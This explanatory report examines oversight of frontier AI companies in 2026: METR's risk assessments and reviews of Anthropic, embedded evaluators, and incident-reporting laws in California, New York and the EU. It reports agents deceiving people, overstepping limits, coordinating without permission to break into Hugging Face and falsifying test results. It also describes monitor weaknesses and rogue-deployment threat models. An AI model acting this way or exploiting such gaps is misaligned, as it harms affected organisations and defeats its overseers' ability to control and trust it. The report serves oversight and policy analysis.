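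METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. The 44 incidents do not show how often agents misbehave, because METR collected them from several sources without a count of all the runs in which something similar could have happened. A company that searches its records more carefully will also contribute more incidents.

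METR drew some of its evidence about opportunity from a separate project, started by an Anthropic employee, in which METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside the company attacking its monitoring. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), he found that agents had overly broad permissions, some cloud computing jobs ran outside the monitoring, and the monitors were easy to manipulate. He also found that the models of the time were "comically bad" at key parts of the process.

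METR judged overall that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The Hugging Face break-in two months after publication fits this assessment fairly well. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission, and OpenAI didn't realize they had attacked another company until days later. It was not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started the runs and the agents were trying to get a high test score rather than to exist independently. There was also little evidence that they could survive a determined effort to stop them.

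Another case shows that METR's method can miss failures the company itself has overlooked. In January, before METR began its assessment, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's machine. Anthropic didn't discover the break-in until August, so it couldn't have included it among the incidents it reported privately. To find such failures, a reviewer needs to be able to search the records independently, however much the company shares of what it knows.

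METR disclosed the terms it had accepted. The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymize private information about themselves, and METR mentioned these redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

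METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected smaller decisions. It rarely contested redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions. These choices probably matter less for judging the companies overall than for identifying which of the four was the most careless.

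### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has also reviewed individual Anthropic documents, starting in 2025 with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model uses its position to undermine its developer or users. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and an internal team's draft review, answered its questions in writing, and let it interview key employees. METR could therefore compare the company's public argument with criticism from Anthropic's own staff.

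In March 2026, METR published a similar review of Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible." However, METR thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was about Anthropic's alignment tests, which the model might have recognized as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

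METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary use, where many people could have noticed a serious problem, but weaker evidence about how the model behaves in hacking tests with safeguards off. The January break-in had happened under those conditions, and neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it.

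METR was more critical of how Anthropic's February 2026 risk report dealt with automated research. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low, partly based on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarized the results.

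Anthropic's argument also had a gap because it focused on whether a model could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before then. Three months later, this became the central issue in Anthropic's August report.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the February conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but its report did not establish that. This weakness may matter more than the conclusion in deciding how far to trust the next report, because reasoning this poor can easily lead a company to the wrong conclusion about a more capable model.

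Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review of the August report's section on misalignment "relatively lightweight." Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or block it entirely but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during Anthropic's prepublication review. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the result: the reviewers questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

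A company's right to block a review can matter even if the company never uses it, because reviewers who know about it may soften their work in advance. Readers also never see the reviews that a company blocks, so the published ones are a favorable sample. Still, critical reviews have been published, which is evidence that Anthropic tolerates a good deal of disagreement.

The terms of METR's work have varied considerably, as the table shows. The November row refers to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

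| METR's work | What reviewers could see | Payment | Redaction | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Best internal models and private information from four companies | None | Companies could remove or anonymize their private information | None over the report, but a company could withdraw silently |
| Hugging Face investigation with Redwood, August | About 1,300 transcripts and conversations with OpenAI researchers | None, but about $400,000 in free model use | OpenAI could remove private information, except the terms of the work | No general veto described |
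| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | None | Anthropic could remove anything, but removed nothing | Yes, unused |
| Assessment of acceleration, November | Internal data and staff interviews | None | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | None over the main conclusions |
| Embedded team, from October | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's own risk staff see them | None | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices |

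METR takes no payment for this work, so it has no fee to lose if it criticizes a company. But it can't assess an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, so it depends on being invited back. A reader commenting below METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report observed that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

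An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer with access to a company similar to an employee's. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer admit a team of embedded evaluators. The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to the proposal on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

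Before the first team started, the companies and evaluators argued over what reviewers could publish. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Someone familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more flexible.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team this access. According to NDTV, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers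 employee-level access*.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has created three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
- Those in the third have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

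SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI had promised a similar approach, but UA.News did not describe a team already working there.

Embedding reviewers could fix the main weakness of the earlier reviews. A reviewer with access to internal systems might find an incident that the company has missed, or a problem that staff recognized but never reported to management. An embedded reviewer at OpenAI in May or June might have seen that one team knew about the agents' message board while incident response staff did not. This would depend on where the reviewers looked, since employees with the same access had missed the significance of those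 warnings.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot do this job. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

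The objection about staffing is understandable, since Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents working at once in August, or about 5,000 for each of the six METR employees. They can't follow that much work, so they will have to sample it and use AI models to read the records, and they will face the same kinds of errors that METR and Redwood encountered at OpenAI. Six people can still do a lot if they concentrate on whether the company's monitors work and how its staff respond to alerts.

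Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, which partly address the concern about authority. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. But these are still the company's own promises. Anthropic chose METR and could choose someone else next year, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor for being difficult. Replacing METR for that reason would damage Anthropic's reputation, which gives METR some protection as long as the public is watching.

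The social ties are harder to assess. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked with or befriended people at the companies. METR has published conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic, so these ties evidently don't prevent criticism. They could still affect which criticisms METR considers worth making, and readers can't measure that.

### The case for an independent investigator

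Embedded evaluators work by invitation, as did the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. By contrast, the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates airplane accidents whether or not the airline and the manufacturer want it to. It can take custody of wreckage, demand documents and testimony, and publish its findings. It doesn't set safety rules or issue fines, so it is free to criticize the agency that does.

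A similar body for AI could have changed the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI chose which transcripts the outside investigators saw. An official investigator could have demanded all of them, looked into OpenAI's response on June 27, and continued past July 13 to the attack on the company's own systems. It could also have ordered OpenAI to keep the research prototype available for replays like those that helped Anthropic learn a lot about its own incidents.

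An investigator that needs no invitation would also have less reason to worry that a damaging report might put off other developers.

Companies have legitimate reasons for confidentiality. A full account of a break-in may teach others how to repeat it, and information essential for judging risk can also be valuable to competitors, as it was in METR's November assessment. Anyone who holds such information, including a government office, becomes a target for thieves.

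These reasons support limits on what an investigator publishes and strict security for what it keeps, but they are much weaker reasons to let a company decide what the investigator sees. Aviation investigations already follow this distinction. Manufacturers contribute engineers and technical knowledge, but the board writes the conclusions and can protect trade secrets. US law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that people have less reason to hide their mistakes from it.

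Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because nobody has settled on methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She therefore wants the evidence about risk to be public, so that researchers can develop standards together instead of relying on a few people's private judgment.

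Her argument weakens the case for confidential audits more than the case for accident investigations. A reviewer needs methods that don't exist yet to certify that next year's models are safe, while an investigator needs records, witnesses and time to find out why OpenAI let a run continue on June 27. Investigations could also produce some of the public evidence Cotra wants, particularly if they cover near misses as well as serious accidents.

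### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognizes four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
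- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and if the risk arises in one of several specified ways, such as through a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The fourth kind of incident doesn't include deception during a test designed to bring it out.

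A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The duty applies whether or not the developer has released the model, so it covers internal use.

Most of the incidents of 2026 would probably not have to be reported. No public account of the Hugging Face break-in describes a death, an injury or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so it could qualify only under the category for deception. In some transcripts, OpenAI's agents did falsify results during a hacking test that was not designed to provoke deception. But they were apparently trying to fool an automated scorer rather than the company's monitors, and lawyers could disagree about whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The case for reporting Anthropic's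 break-ins under this category is even weaker, because the company found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done.

The law therefore covers disasters better than warning signs. An AI agent can break into a company's systems and take its data without triggering a report, provided nobody is hurt and the agent doesn't deceive its developer in the way the law specifies. Aviation safety depends heavily on learning from comparable near misses.

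SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Officials could therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model long before the public does. But the developer makes the assessment and writes the summary, so the state learns only what the developer has noticed and considers important.

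Nobody routinely checks these reports against a developer's records. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks the law for up to $1 million per violation, which would pay for about two days of OpenAI's search of its own records for misbehavior. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and this may do more to reveal concealed incidents than the fine does to discourage concealment.

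Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, so the strength of this duty depends partly on what they put in the framework. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticized Anthropic for creating a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its main safety policy and, he says, contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also noted that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

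The public can't use state records to find out whether a developer reported any of the 2026 incidents, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that anonymizes and combines the information. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing what a company told the state with what it told them.

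SB 53 does not settle who should check developers' claims. Two other California bills addressed that question in 2025. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models receive some protection from lawsuits. Developers could then have an incentive to choose the most lenient body. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enroll with the state and that people be able to report auditors' misconduct. Such a register could help outsiders spot an unsuitable auditor, but it would not give the auditor access to a developer's records.

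### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, too late to cover the incidents of 2026. It follows California's approach but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The shorter deadline prioritizes an early warning over a complete account, and OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company had learned to do the same from the Medicare breach.

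The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay." These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, severe disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives signatories two days to make a first report of serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

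The Act mainly covers models on the European market and generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on sale. It is unclear whether it applies to the Hugging Face break-in, because most of the agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, while some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. But the code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, so internal use isn't entirely outside the European system.

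European officials have stronger powers to check on developers than California's do. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate models itself or through independent experts, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code also calls for signatories to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Of the arrangements described here, the Commission's role comes closest to that of an investigator who can act without a developer's permission, though its main purpose is to enforce the Act rather than to explain accidents.

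Suppose that three of the year's incidents had met the legal definitions and that all these deadlines had applied. The table compares the dates on which reports would have been due with the date on which the developer first told the organizations affected:

| Incident | Developer knew | New York, 72 hours | EU code, 5 days | California, 15 days | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
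| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 20 | July 23 | July 25 | August 4 | July 20 |
| Three break-ins during tests (Anthropic) | July 24 | July 27 | July 29 | August 8 | July 27, for two organizations |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | August 11 | August 14 | August 16 | August 26 | September 10 |

Only the Medicare notice came later than all three deadlines. A deadline that starts on discovery would not have shortened the longer delays before discovery, such as the about three months between Anthropic's first April break-in and its July review. To shorten those, a law would have to require developers to search their records regularly or let someone else search them. These reports also go to a government office, so even a prompt one might not have reached the Australian agency whose portal the agent had entered.

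### The White House accord and federal law

The US federal approach is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. The signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic cites this promise and Amodei's proposal as reasons for admitting METR.

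The accord is not legally enforceable, so a signatory that chose a weak auditor or ignored a strong one would face criticism but no penalty. It still extends the idea of outside review to some companies that had not made Anthropic's commitment. Its value will depend on whether auditors get the kind of access METR has now or the kind it had for the October review, when it worked from a single document.

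Congress could replace both the accord and the state laws. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill, which later leaked. Calvin says it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act. He did not find it clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, and pointed out that in June he had publicly called for the government to have the power to block model releases.
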